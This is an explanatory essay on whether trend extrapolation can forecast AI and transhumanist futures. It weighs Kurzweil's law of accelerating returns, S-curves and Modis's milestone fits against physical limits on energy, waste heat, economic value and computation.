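# Can Past Technological Growth Be Extrapolated to Forecast AI and Transhumanist Futures?

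## What is extrapolated, and the objection from physics

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by assuming that a measured past pattern of change will continue. Many predictions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), greatly extended lives and the settlement of space rely on it. A forecaster takes a quantity that has grown steadily for decades, such as the computing power that $1,000 buys, and projects the year it will reach a chosen level, such as the processing power of a human brain. Critics, several of them physicists, argue that the growth came from a limited stock of discoveries about nature and will stop when it reaches physical limits.

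The practice is more than a century old. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The best-known forecaster of this kind is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he expected the twenty-first century to bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001, because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Heads of AI companies reason similarly. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.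 He compared this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He used the faster popular figure of 18 months, which works out to a factor of only 1.6 a year.

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that such reasoning neglects the physical reality of computation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) In a passage reproduced in Appel's *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), he complains that people discuss superintelligence and hardware improvement like philosophical thought experiments. The physicist Tom Murphy doubts that technological change is accelerating. In *You Call this Progress?*, published on Do the Math, he imagines someone who fell asleep in 1950 and wakes today. The sleeper would take a mobile phone for a cordless telephone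 and a computer for an interactive television, and only satellite navigation would look like magic. Murphy calls the ever-rising pace of change "just a fun story".

### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage per unit of time, so that it doubles at equal intervals. If N₀ is the starting amount and d the doubling time, the amount after a time t is

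N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

A quantity that starts at 1,000 and doubles every two years reaches 32,000 after ten years, or five doublings. It reaches 1,024,000 after twenty years and just over a billion after forty. Each doubling adds more than all the earlier growth put together, which is why exponential growth tends to surprise people who have lived through its early part. Transistor counts grew at a similar rate. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of the 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker says they rose by a factor of about two million between 1971 and 2014, which is about 21 doublings in 43 years.

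Growth towards a fixed ceiling takes a different path. An epidemic is a standard case, and the blogger Scott Alexander uses it in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026): cases multiply while most people are still open to infection, then level off as the virus runs out of new hosts. The result is an S-curve, also known as a sigmoid or logistic curve:

S(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

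Here K is the ceiling, r the growth rate at the start, e the constant 2.718…, and t₀ the midpoint, or inflection point, when growth starts to slow down. The early doubling time is 0.693/r. If the quantity in the example has a ceiling of 1,024,000 and the same early doubling time of two years, its midpoint falls in year 20.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve | S-curve as share of exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
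| 0 | 1,000 | 999 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 32,000 | 31,030 | 97% |
| 16 | 256,000 | 204,800 | 80% |
| 20 | 1,024,000 | 512,000 | 50% |
| 24 | 4,096,000 | 819,200 | 20% |
| 30 | 32,768,000 | 992,970 | 3% |

The percentage by which the S-curve falls short of the exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At 3% of the ceiling the gap is 3%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. At the midpoint the exponential is twice as high as the S-curve. Multiplying the ceiling K by ten in this example delays the midpoint by only 3.3 doublings, or less than seven years.

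A forecaster who has only early data therefore has little hope of locating the ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) tries to infer it from the early and middle stages of logistic growth and finds an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, mentions the stricter view that no estimate of the ceiling should be trusted before growth reaches its midpoint. Sometimes the early data contain no information about the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) gives the example of a new product whose first buyers differ from the majority, who may or may not buy it later.

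Sceptics can err by predicting that growth will level off too soon, just as enthusiasts can err by leaving the levelling-off out of their forecasts. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil who has fitted S-curves to many historical series, fitted one to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United States at about 92% and still rising.

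Charts of technological progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step upwards stands for multiplication by the same factor: 1,000, then 10,000, then 100,000. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives

log N(t) = log N₀ + (t/d) × log 2

This is the equation of a straight line, and the shorter the doubling time, the steeper the line. Kurzweil drew such a chart for the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. An S-curve on the same axis also begins as a nearly straight line, and only later bends and flattens. A straight run of points is therefore good evidence of steady percentage growth up to the last point, but weak evidence about where the bend will come.

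### Transhumanist futures and the trends behind them

A transhumanist future is one in which technology greatly extends human life, ability or reach, for instance by halting ageing, copying minds into computers or settling space. These aims come from a movement that formed in the 1980s and 1990s. In *The Transhumanist Declaration*, Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998) hoped to overcome ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and "our confinement to planet Earth". In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) added superintelligent machines and uploading, which means running a particular brain's detailed computational processes on a computer. An uploaded person could keep back-up copies and travel as information at the speed of light.

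Forecasters put dates on transhumanist hopes by extrapolating trends. Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and ten billion times as much around 2049. He also estimated that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per linear dimension per decade, and expected that by 2030 there would be robots the size of blood cells that could scan a living brain from inside its capillaries. He extrapolated the speed of DNA sequencing and the resolution of brain scanners as well. More recent AI forecasts use other measures, including the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

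In each case, the measured quantity differs from the hoped-for result. Computing power per dollar is a measured trend, but a machine that thinks like a person also needs the right software. Kurzweil himself calls adequate hardware a necessary but not sufficient condition. Shrinking components make a brain-scanning robot more conceivable but do not show that anyone can build one. Bostrom was more guarded. According to Fisher and Severini, he argued in 2009 that a posthuman future depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and he thought both likely but not certain.

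### The objection in four steps

Critics seldom set out the objection from physics as a formal argument. Assembled from what several of them have written, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The forecasts rest on roughly 150 years of rapid technological growth.
2. That growth exploited a few great discoveries about nature: thermodynamics (the physics of heat and work), electromagnetism, and quantum mechanics (the physics of matter at the scale of atoms).
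3. That stock of insight is used up, and physical limits lie ahead.
4. So the growth cannot be extrapolated.

Kurzweil would reject the first premise, because he traces the acceleration back through the whole evolution of life. Becker thinks this longer trend is an illusion produced by a list of milestones that favours recent events.

The second premise fits modern electronics well. The Nobel-winning physicist Frank Wilczek writes in *Have We Come to the End of Physics?* (2019) that transistors, lasers, satellite navigation and nuclear power would be unthinkable without quantum physics and relativity. The premise fits the steam age less well. José Luis Ricón points out on the blog Nintil that steam engines worked before thermodynamics existed to explain them.

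The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which few critics state so strongly. Becker writes that inventors have increasingly used up the easy opportunities from nineteenth- and early twentieth-century science, but also that there will probably always be new ideas, though finding them will take more and more resources. Growth can continue even as ideas get harder to find, if enough people look for them.

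The premise also combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that devices have physical limits. A silicon atom is about 0.2 nanometres across, and nobody can build a silicon transistor out of less than one atom, even if physicists discover new forces. The second is that nobody will discover a new fundamental law, particle or force that makes new technology possible. Ricón gives this about a 90% chance, but says explicitly that it does not mean an end to technological progress. Similarly, Wilczek holds that physicists knew all the principles behind twenty-first-century technology by the 1950s, but he still looks forward to quantum computers and better sensors.

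The history of flight shows that the limits of one technology need not limit its successor. Alexander reads the airspeed record as three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limit and was replaced by a better one. Moving from propellers to jets took a great deal of engineering but no new law of nature. Progress eventually stopped at around 3,500 km/h, which he attributes partly to a lack of economic and political will to develop anything faster.

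The two claims are related in one way. If no useful new physics remains to be discovered, the limits that physicists calculate from known laws are final. But the conclusion in step 4 depends on how far away those limits are, which is a separate question.

### For ever, for a century, or for ten years

"Will it continue?" can mean three things. If it means "forever", the two sides hardly disagree. Becker writes that the only guaranteed thing about an exponential trend is that it will end, and Alexander accepts this as technically true. Holden Karnofsky, who takes seriously the chance of an explosion in economic growth, agrees. He notes in Cold Takes' *This Can't Go On* that the galaxy has too few atoms to sustain the present rate of growth for another 10,000 years. Growth of 2% a year over that time would multiply the world economy by about 10^86. Even Kurzweil expects computing to stop growing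 once intelligence has saturated the universe.

Whether physical limits will stop the growth of computing power within a century is an open question. Kurzweil expected the limits of matter and energy to become an issue within a couple of centuries, though not in this one. Vinding, in *The future of growth*, cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that computing power, if it doubled every two years, would reach its theoretical limits within 250 years, though Lloyd thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long. A century of growth at that rate would take only 50 of those 125 doublings, so it would not reach the theoretical limits. Practical limits of cost, materials and engineering can stop the trend much earlier, and Kurzweil himself expected silicon transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest. A forecast for 2100 therefore relies on successor technologies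 that nobody has yet brought to market.

A forecast for the next five to ten years depends on whether the particular trend is close to slowing, which in turn depends on things like factories under construction, research budgets and the state of current designs. The size of the galaxy and the theoretical limits of computation are irrelevant over this period. Some sceptics limit themselves to it on principle. Fisher and Severini report that the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years because he distrusted anything longer.

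Much of the disagreement is thus about timing. Kurzweil has said that he and Modis differ only over how long the S-curves will take to level off. According to Becker, Kurzweil expects AI to do everything a human can do by 2029, and people to merge with it by 2045. The first date is three years away, so a ceiling two centuries off would not affect it. The second is nineteen years away, long enough for nine or ten more doublings at the pace of Moore's law, or growth by a factor of about 700.

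## The case that progress accelerates across successive technologies

Kurzweil agrees with his critics that every technology eventually levels off, and he describes Moore's law as an S-curve. His long-range forecasts assume that as one technology nears its limit, engineers look for another. Because they design it with better tools than their predecessors had, it arrives sooner and improves faster. Plotted together, the successive S-curves form an overall curve that keeps rising exponentially. Kurzweil calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns. If it holds, computing could keep improving after silicon chips reach their limit.

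### From census machines to integrated circuits

Kurzweil's best evidence is his series of 49 calculators and computers. It starts with the electromechanical machines that processed the 1890 US census and runs through four later technologies: relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last of the five. By the 1950s, as Kurzweil recalls in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller and cheaper, and this created pressure to find a replacement. A forecast based on the limits of vacuum tubes would have badly underestimated the future of computing.

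On a logarithmic axis Kurzweil's points curve upwards instead of following a straight line, because the doubling time itself shrank: three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001. He summed up the series in a formula:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil calls the growth double exponential because the formula's exponent contains an exponential term. Under this formula, the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and about eight months in 2045.

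He also offers a small mathematical model of the acceleration. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their power:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV

Together these give dW/dt = abW, the equation of ordinary exponential growth. He then adds that spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially. More machines help design the next ones, so dW/dt = abN(t)W. The percentage growth rate, abN(t), rises with spending, so W grows as a double exponential.

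This can continue only if the constant b, the knowledge gained from a given amount of computing, does not fall as the easier improvements run out. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer at Berkeley and a director of Intel, told Becker that Kurzweil's law may be too simple, because complexity also grows exponentially as technology advances. Spending must also keep growing exponentially, but it cannot outgrow the economy forever.

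Other series show similar growth. The internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later. When the Human Genome Project began, critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the speed of the time. It finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. When output doubles every year, about half the work gets done in the final year. In 2010 Kurzweil added that the amount of information a given slice of radio spectrum can carry had doubled every 30 months since Marconi's transmissions of 1897. He noted that computing had grown smoothly through two world wars and the Great Depression.

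Becker objects that the computing series starts at a convenient point. It leaves out the abacus, the Antikythera mechanism (an ancient Greek astronomical calculator) and Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century engines, and calculation made no comparable progress over those millennia. The omission matters more to the claim that the law describes all of history than to the narrower claim that computing power per dollar grew exponentially throughout the twentieth century. But that century contains only four changes of technology, which are few cases from which to conclude that another will always come in time.

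### Kurzweil on physical limits

Kurzweil addresses physical limits, and Becker gives him credit for that. His 2001 essay takes up the standard objection that growth runs out of resources, as it does when rabbits reach a new continent, multiply, and run short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources: the growing power of its own tools and the variety of its surroundings. For technology, that variety means human ingenuity and changing markets.

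He has been inconsistent about when growth will reach the limits of matter and energy. In 2001 he said it would not happen this century. By 2010 he expected it late in the century, after intelligence had expanded trillions of times, though he still called the limits "not very limiting". A trillionfold increase requires about 40 doublings, which would take 40 years at one doubling a year, or 80 years at the Moore's law pace of one every two years.

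In the 2010 essay, Kurzweil also narrowed the law. He had applied it "to all of technology" in 2001, but now restricted it to information technologies, on the grounds that computing, storing or sending a bit takes vanishingly little material. The narrower law doesn't cover razors, which critics had raised by asking why they had not reached eight blades. The same reasoning excludes aircraft and rockets. Kurzweil does think a field can become an information technology, and he thinks medicine did so once biologists could read the genome.

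Brain scanning is a difficult case even for the narrower law. Kurzweil included it and reported that its resolution was doubling every year, but according to Becker, the best non-invasive scans of living human brains in 2024 were not noticeably sharper than those from 2000.

### The intelligence explosion, 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil uses the word Singularity for a period of change so rapid that it breaks the continuity of human history. Faster computers alone would not bring it about, so he also relies on an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and, Becker reports, had thought in 1962 that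 it was likely by 1978. Vinge took up the argument in 1993 and gave it the thirty-year deadline that expired in 2023. He also argued, as Fisher and Severini note, that competition would drive people to build such machines.

Good reasoned that if people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, progress will speed up, whenever that happens. His argument does not rest on a measured trend. Kurzweil uses his curves to predict AI that matches people in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, by which time he expects the merger with machines to have multiplied human intelligence a billionfold. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be taken for human in conversation. He defended both dates in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and again in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

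The 2045 date depends heavily on continued acceleration. By Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 will buy about two million times as much computing in 2045 as in 2029. If computing power instead doubled every two years, it would increase by a factor of 256 over those sixteen years.

Hardware has fallen behind the formula, under which $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain by about 2023. Becker estimates that personal computers perform around a trillion operations per second, 20,000 times too few. Graphics cards, which run much of today's AI software, come much closer, but no $1,000 card of 2023 reached Kurzweil's figure.

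### Milestones from the Big Bang to the internet

Kurzweil also traces the acceleration back to long before computers. He lists milestones in the evolution of life and in human history, and finds that they come ever closer together: the first cells took billions of years, the main animal body plans tens of millions, and recent inventions such as the World Wide Web only a few years. He concludes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which leads to his forecast of 20,000 years of progress in one century. Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the pace of 2001 add up to 20,460 years of progress at that pace.

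Becker thinks the milestones reflect how people remember the past. He borrows a game from the critic Chuck Klosterman in which players name one real person from each century, going backwards. Most people manage the nineteenth century easily, struggle with the seventeenth and give up well before the twelfth, even though the twelfth century was eventful too. Kurzweil's list leaves out gunpowder, Newton's physics, the germ theory of disease, the periodic table and the railway, none of which fit the pattern. His biological milestones are mostly steps towards human beings, as if evolution had been heading for them.

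Selective memory can produce such a pattern by itself. If a historian remembers one great event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10, the gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, and on logarithmic axes they form a straight line leading to the present day. A historian in 1500 who remembered events in the same way would have found the same acceleration leading to 1500.

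Kurzweil found the same trend in lists from fifteen sources. That rules out one compiler's quirk, but not a bias that all fifteen compilers share because they live at about the same time. A list of remembered events is poor evidence that the rate of change doubles every decade, although technology certainly changed more slowly in the Stone Age than it does now.

Much of Kurzweil's milestone data came from Modis, who draws the opposite conclusion from it. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, starts from 28 milestones, most of them clusters of events, which he compiled from thirteen sources. He assumes that all 28 are equally important, and that the importance of a milestone equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the length of the quiet period that follows. The added complexity is then

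ΔC = I/ΔT

where I is the importance and ΔT the wait until the next milestone. A short wait therefore means a large jump in complexity. The method yields 27 values, because nobody could yet say how long the wait after the 28th milestone, dated to 1990, would be.

Modis fitted both a logistic and an exponential curve to these values, spacing the milestones evenly instead of by calendar year. The two curves fit about equally well, except that the exponential overshoots the most recent value. Both curves also predict the complexity of future milestones, which can be converted into dates. With I set to 1, a complexity of 0.0223 means a wait of 1/0.0223, or about 45 years.

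| Milestone | Date from logistic fit | Date from exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

In the exponential column, each wait is a little under half the one before. The waits add up to a finite time, so infinitely many milestones should have occurred by about 2022. Growth is called hyperbolic when its percentage rate rises so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. World population once grew this way. In 1960, researchers at the University of Illinois extrapolated two thousand years of data and calculated, tongue in cheek, that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Its growth rate peaked at 2.2% a year in 1963 and had fallen to 0.9% by 2023, according to Becker. Kurzweil's double exponential is less extreme because it gives a finite value for every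 date. He says the Singularity would look like a rupture only to people of limited intelligence.

Modis argues that none of the five milestones in the exponential column has happened, because nothing since the 1990s compares with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He concludes that complexity has peaked and will soon decline. The missing milestones are strong evidence against the exponential fit but weaker evidence for his own logistic curve, which predicts no milestone until 2033. They also depend on Modis's judgment of what qualifies. Counting the AI systems released since 2022 as the 29th milestone would place it about a decade before the logistic date and more than a decade after the exponential one. Modis's data also stop at the logistic curve's midpoint (50.1% of its ceiling in 1990), which is too early to estimate the ceiling with any confidence.

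Modis supports the expected decline with a comparison from physics. Cream floating on coffee is easy to describe, and so is coffee with the cream fully mixed in, but the swirls in between are complicated. Complexity rises and then falls like this in a closed system, but he describes the world of the milestones as an open one.

Kurzweil replies that he and Modis differ only over how long the S-curves take to level off. This concedes a good deal, since even the next milestone shifts by 24 years between the two fits. Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's Department of Government, think both men are wrong to fit one curve to the whole of history in the first place. An S-curve suits a quantity with a built-in maximum, such as the percentage of people online. They argue that applying one to history in general assumes what the curve is meant to explain.

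Fisher and Severini also criticise Kurzweil for turning an observation about computer hardware into a story about the purpose of the universe, in which the Singularity is humanity's "destiny". Belief in such a destiny leaves little room for wars, economic crises or political choices to affect the outcome. They argue that the forecasters carry a heavy burden of proof, because the forecasts depend on history continuing to work as it has so far. They do not claim to have shown that the forecasts are false.

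### Air speed: a successor that did not come

The air-speed record rose through a similar succession of technologies until 1976. Propeller aircraft held it before the Second World War, reaching 755 km/h in 1939. A jet raised it to 976 km/h in 1945, and on 28 July 1976 a Lockheed SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft reached 3,530 km/h, which is still the official record for crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines. If the record had kept growing at its average rate between 1945 and 1976, it would now be around 29,000 km/h, slightly faster than a satellite in low orbit.

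Astral Codex Ten attributes this stop to a lack of economic and political will. Faster flight was physically possible, since the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, had reached about 7,270 km/h in 1967. Later events fit the explanation. The US Air Force retired the SR-71 in 1998 without a faster aircraft to replace it. Lockheed Martin proposed a successor, the SR-72, in 2013, but no test flight had been confirmed by 2025.

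Becker describes a similar pattern in the fastest speed at which any human has travelled. It rose from the gallop of a horse through trains, cars, aeroplanes and rockets to 39,938 km/h in May 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon. Writing in 2025, Becker reported no faster journey. He says the historical reasons for this are arguably political, but he argues that budgets became decisive only because going appreciably faster is so expensive that few besides large states can afford it, and no breakthrough has made it easier.

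The comparison with computing favours Kurzweil here. Doubling an aircraft's speed quadruples its kinetic energy and makes drag and heating much worse. For several decades, shrinking transistors made them cheaper as well as faster, so each generation of chips found more buyers than the last and helped pay for the next. Kurzweil restricts his law to information technologies, which fits this difference. But the advantage lasts only while each new generation is worth its price, and computing can also reach the limits of one technology before the next is ready. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that molecular computing with carbon nanotubes would take over when silicon transistors stopped shrinking, which was due about now, but Becker thinks this is unlikely to happen soon.

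### Kurzweil's forecasting record

In 2010, Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 that he had published a decade earlier in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and put his own accuracy at 86%. That figure includes 115 predictions he judged entirely correct and 12 he judged "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a year or two. He called 17 of the others partially correct and 3 wrong.

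Kurzweil marked his own predictions generously. He had predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he counted this as correct by classing music players and cameras as computers. His evidence for computers embedded in clothing included a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and defended this by saying that IBM would switch one on in 2012. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* finds the same looseness in his 2005 claim that computers would disappear by 2010. If smartphones and pocket organisers count as the disappearance of the computer, it had already happened when he made the claim. Kurzweil replies that his critics select the few failures, and that they had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries, not by a few years.

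Independent assessors have given Kurzweil much lower scores. Nine volunteers judged whether 172 statements from the same book had come true by 2011. Of their 531 verdicts, 43% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. Another 34 volunteers judged 105 of his predictions for 2019. About half of their verdicts were "false", and about a quarter were favourable. The lowest score, 7%, comes from a blogger working alone from a list of predictions on Wikipedia.

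Part of the gap comes from how assessors count predictions. Kurzweil predicted that long-distance traffic would use intelligent roads while most local roads stayed conventional. One assessor might count this as a single failure, while another might count a failure and a success. Many of the predictions also depend on the same trend in computing, so they tend to succeed or fail together. No one knows how a well-informed guesser in 1999 would have scored, so 43% may be respectable for forecasts that were often specific.

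Kurzweil did best where a prediction followed closely from cheaper computing. In 1990 he forecast that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000, and one did in 1997. He did badly with virtual reality. The volunteers who marked his 2019 predictions unanimously judged five false, all of them about lifelike virtual contact between people. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images, and another was that people would often prefer a virtual encounter even when the other person was nearby. He could not work out from the price of computing how soon engineers would learn to imitate touch, or how many people would want them to.

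## The case that physical limits rule out continued exponential growth

Kurzweil's argument relies on engineers finding a new technology whenever an old one levels off. Limits on energy, heat or the number of atoms within reach would stop every successor as well. Critics who appeal to these limits usually calculate how many years a familiar growth rate could continue before it gave an impossible result. Their answers range from about 250 years to about 10,000, depending on the quantity.

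### Energy use at 2.3% a year

World energy use has typically grown by 2–3% a year over the past century. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), Murphy extended this trend at 2.3% a year, a convenient rate because it multiplies energy use by ten each century. The world now uses about 18 terawatts (trillion watts) of power. At 2.3% growth, that would reach about 100 terawatts in 2100 and 1,000 in 2200.

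The Earth intercepts about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight, a little under 10,000 times present energy use. At Murphy's rate, energy use grows by a factor of 10,000 in four centuries. After about 1,300 years people would need more energy than the Sun gives off, and after another 1,100 they would need more than all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way give off. The last step is impossible with any technology, because light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

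Exponential growth in energy use could exhaust even a far more abundant fuel within centuries. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater, could one day fuel nuclear fusion. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that the oceans' deuterium holds more than twenty million times as much energy as all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. It would last about 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use, but only about 680 years if energy use grew by 3% a year.

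Murphy offers the calculation as an illustration of "the absurdity of blind extrapolation", not as a prediction, and expects growth in energy use to end much sooner. He points out that fossil fuels made most of the past growth possible and that the growth rate has been falling for fifty years. In Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, he put the end of physical growth "within a century or two at the latest". That deadline depends on his judgment about fuels and resources, since the calculation alone allows four centuries.

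Energy use could also level off well below the ceiling without any disaster. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) examines ten detailed scenarios for human civilisation 1,000 years from now. In all ten, including those in which people have spread beyond the Earth, they use less energy than is available from sunlight in the region they occupy.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Murphy sets the heat coming in, from sunlight and human activity, equal to the heat going out. The surface temperature in kelvin is then

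T = [(F(1 − α) + p₀e^(rt)) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

Here F is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), α the share that the Earth reflects (0.293), and σ a physical constant (5.67 × 10^−8). Human waste heat in the year 2000, p₀, was about 0.11 watts for each square metre of the Earth's disc as seen from the Sun. The growth rate r is 0.023, t is the number of years since 2000, and the 33 degrees stand for the natural greenhouse effect. The formula gives the following results:

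| Year | Waste heat (watts per square metre of disc) | Warming from waste heat (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 1.1 | 0.07 |
| 2200 | 11 | 0.7 |
| 2300 | 110 | 7 |
| 2400 | 1,100 | 54 |

Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water around 2430. Waste heat would add little warming this century, but Murphy notes that on this path it would rival climate change in the next century and soon overtake it.

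Even power plants that emit no carbon dioxide, such as fusion plants, would produce waste heat. This heat is negligible today. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put it at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added. But they find that even 1% annual growth in energy use would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

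Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight a panel absorbs would have warmed the ground anyway. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, perfectly black panels on ground of average brightness add heat equal to 30% of the power they collect. At Murphy's growth rate, this reduction would postpone a given amount of warming by only about 50 years, and solar power on Earth would reach its own limit at about the same time.

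### From a limit on energy to a limit on the economy

The economy could keep growing even if energy use stopped growing. The world has been using about 1% less energy per dollar of output each year, so its economy can grow by 3% while its energy use grows by 2%. Economists call this decoupling, and many expect it to continue as people spend more of their income on services.

Murphy argues that decoupling must stop too. Suppose physical resources make up half of the economy when their supply stops growing, and the whole economy keeps growing by 2.3% a year. Physical resources would make up 5% of the economy after one century and 0.5% after two. *Economic Growth Limits*, adapted from a chapter of Murphy's textbook, converts these percentages into working time. A person who at first works 1,000 hours a year to pay for food, clothing, heating, transport and manufactured goods would need to work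 only six minutes a year for them after four centuries.

Murphy finds this ludicrous, since one person could then afford to buy up the world's food and energy and raise the price. He concludes that essentials will always take some minimum share of spending, and that the economy will stop growing when their share falls to that minimum. If the minimum is 10%, the economy in his example can grow fivefold over about 70 years after its physical part stops growing.

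Murphy's argument has a gap, because a resource in fixed supply can keep its share of spending if its price rises as fast as incomes. Energy could then take 10% of everyone's budget indefinitely, and nobody could buy it all. People could keep getting better medicine, software or films from the same amount of energy. To rule this out, Murphy would need to show that the value people can get from a given amount of matter and energy is limited.

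### How much value an atom can hold

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Limits To Growth* (2009) that physical limits rule out continued exponential growth. He starts with ten billion people and a world economy that doubles every fifteen years. After 10,000 years, the economy would be 10^200 times as large. The galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

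A doubling every fifteen years means growth of 4.7% a year, well above the recent rate of about 3%. Karnofsky makes the same calculation in Cold Takes with growth of only 2%. The economy would then grow by a factor of 3 × 10^70 in 8,200 years, so each atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies the size of today's. Most of those atoms would be out of reach, because even at the speed of light people could reach only a small part of the galaxy in that time.

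Bryan Caplan, another economist, rejected the premise. In an Econlib post (2009), he expected working virtual reality within a century and saw no reason growth could not continue inside simulations. "Economics is about value, not matter," he objected. In a second post (2009), he imagined a universe with one inhabitant and a virtual reality machine in which whatever that person thinks comes true. He asked why we should not call that person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours if they find this as good as reality.

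Hanson replied by asking what risks people would take for such a life. In his example, a person lives at subsistence level and their satisfaction rises with the square root of income. They can either take today's average income, twenty times subsistence level, for certain, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive 10^140 times subsistence level only if every die shows a one. By the square-root rule, they should choose the dice. Hanson thinks no experience humans can have is worth such odds.

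Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, tries to be as generous as possible. He supposes that the best second of a person's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy becomes a person who enjoys a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2% a year would reach that level in about 9,000 years. After another 1,200 years, each atom would need a year some 20 billion times better still. (Karnofsky puts the number of seconds in a year ten times too high, but correcting this brings the date forward by only 116 years.)

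These arguments depend on intuitions about how good an experience can be, and Karnofsky says he never meant his as a proof. They are less secure than the arguments from limits on energy and heat, which follow from well-tested physics. But Caplan's side must also make the strong assumption that the value people get from each atom can keep doubling for thousands of years.

### Limits on computation

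The physics of computing gives firmer numbers. In 2000 Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the highest possible speed of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. According to quantum mechanics, any system needs a minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, and this time is shorter the more energy it has. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

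2E / πħ

operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule seconds. If the whole mass of the computer counts as energy (E = mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules), the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Computers of the time managed about 10^10. The gap of forty powers of ten equals about 133 doublings, or 266 years at one doubling every two years, which Lloyd rounds to 250.

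The ultimate laptop, as Lloyd calls it, would be almost impossible to build. Its memory would be at about a billion degrees and resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take slightly more power than the Sun produces. Lloyd stresses that engineers may never reach the limit.

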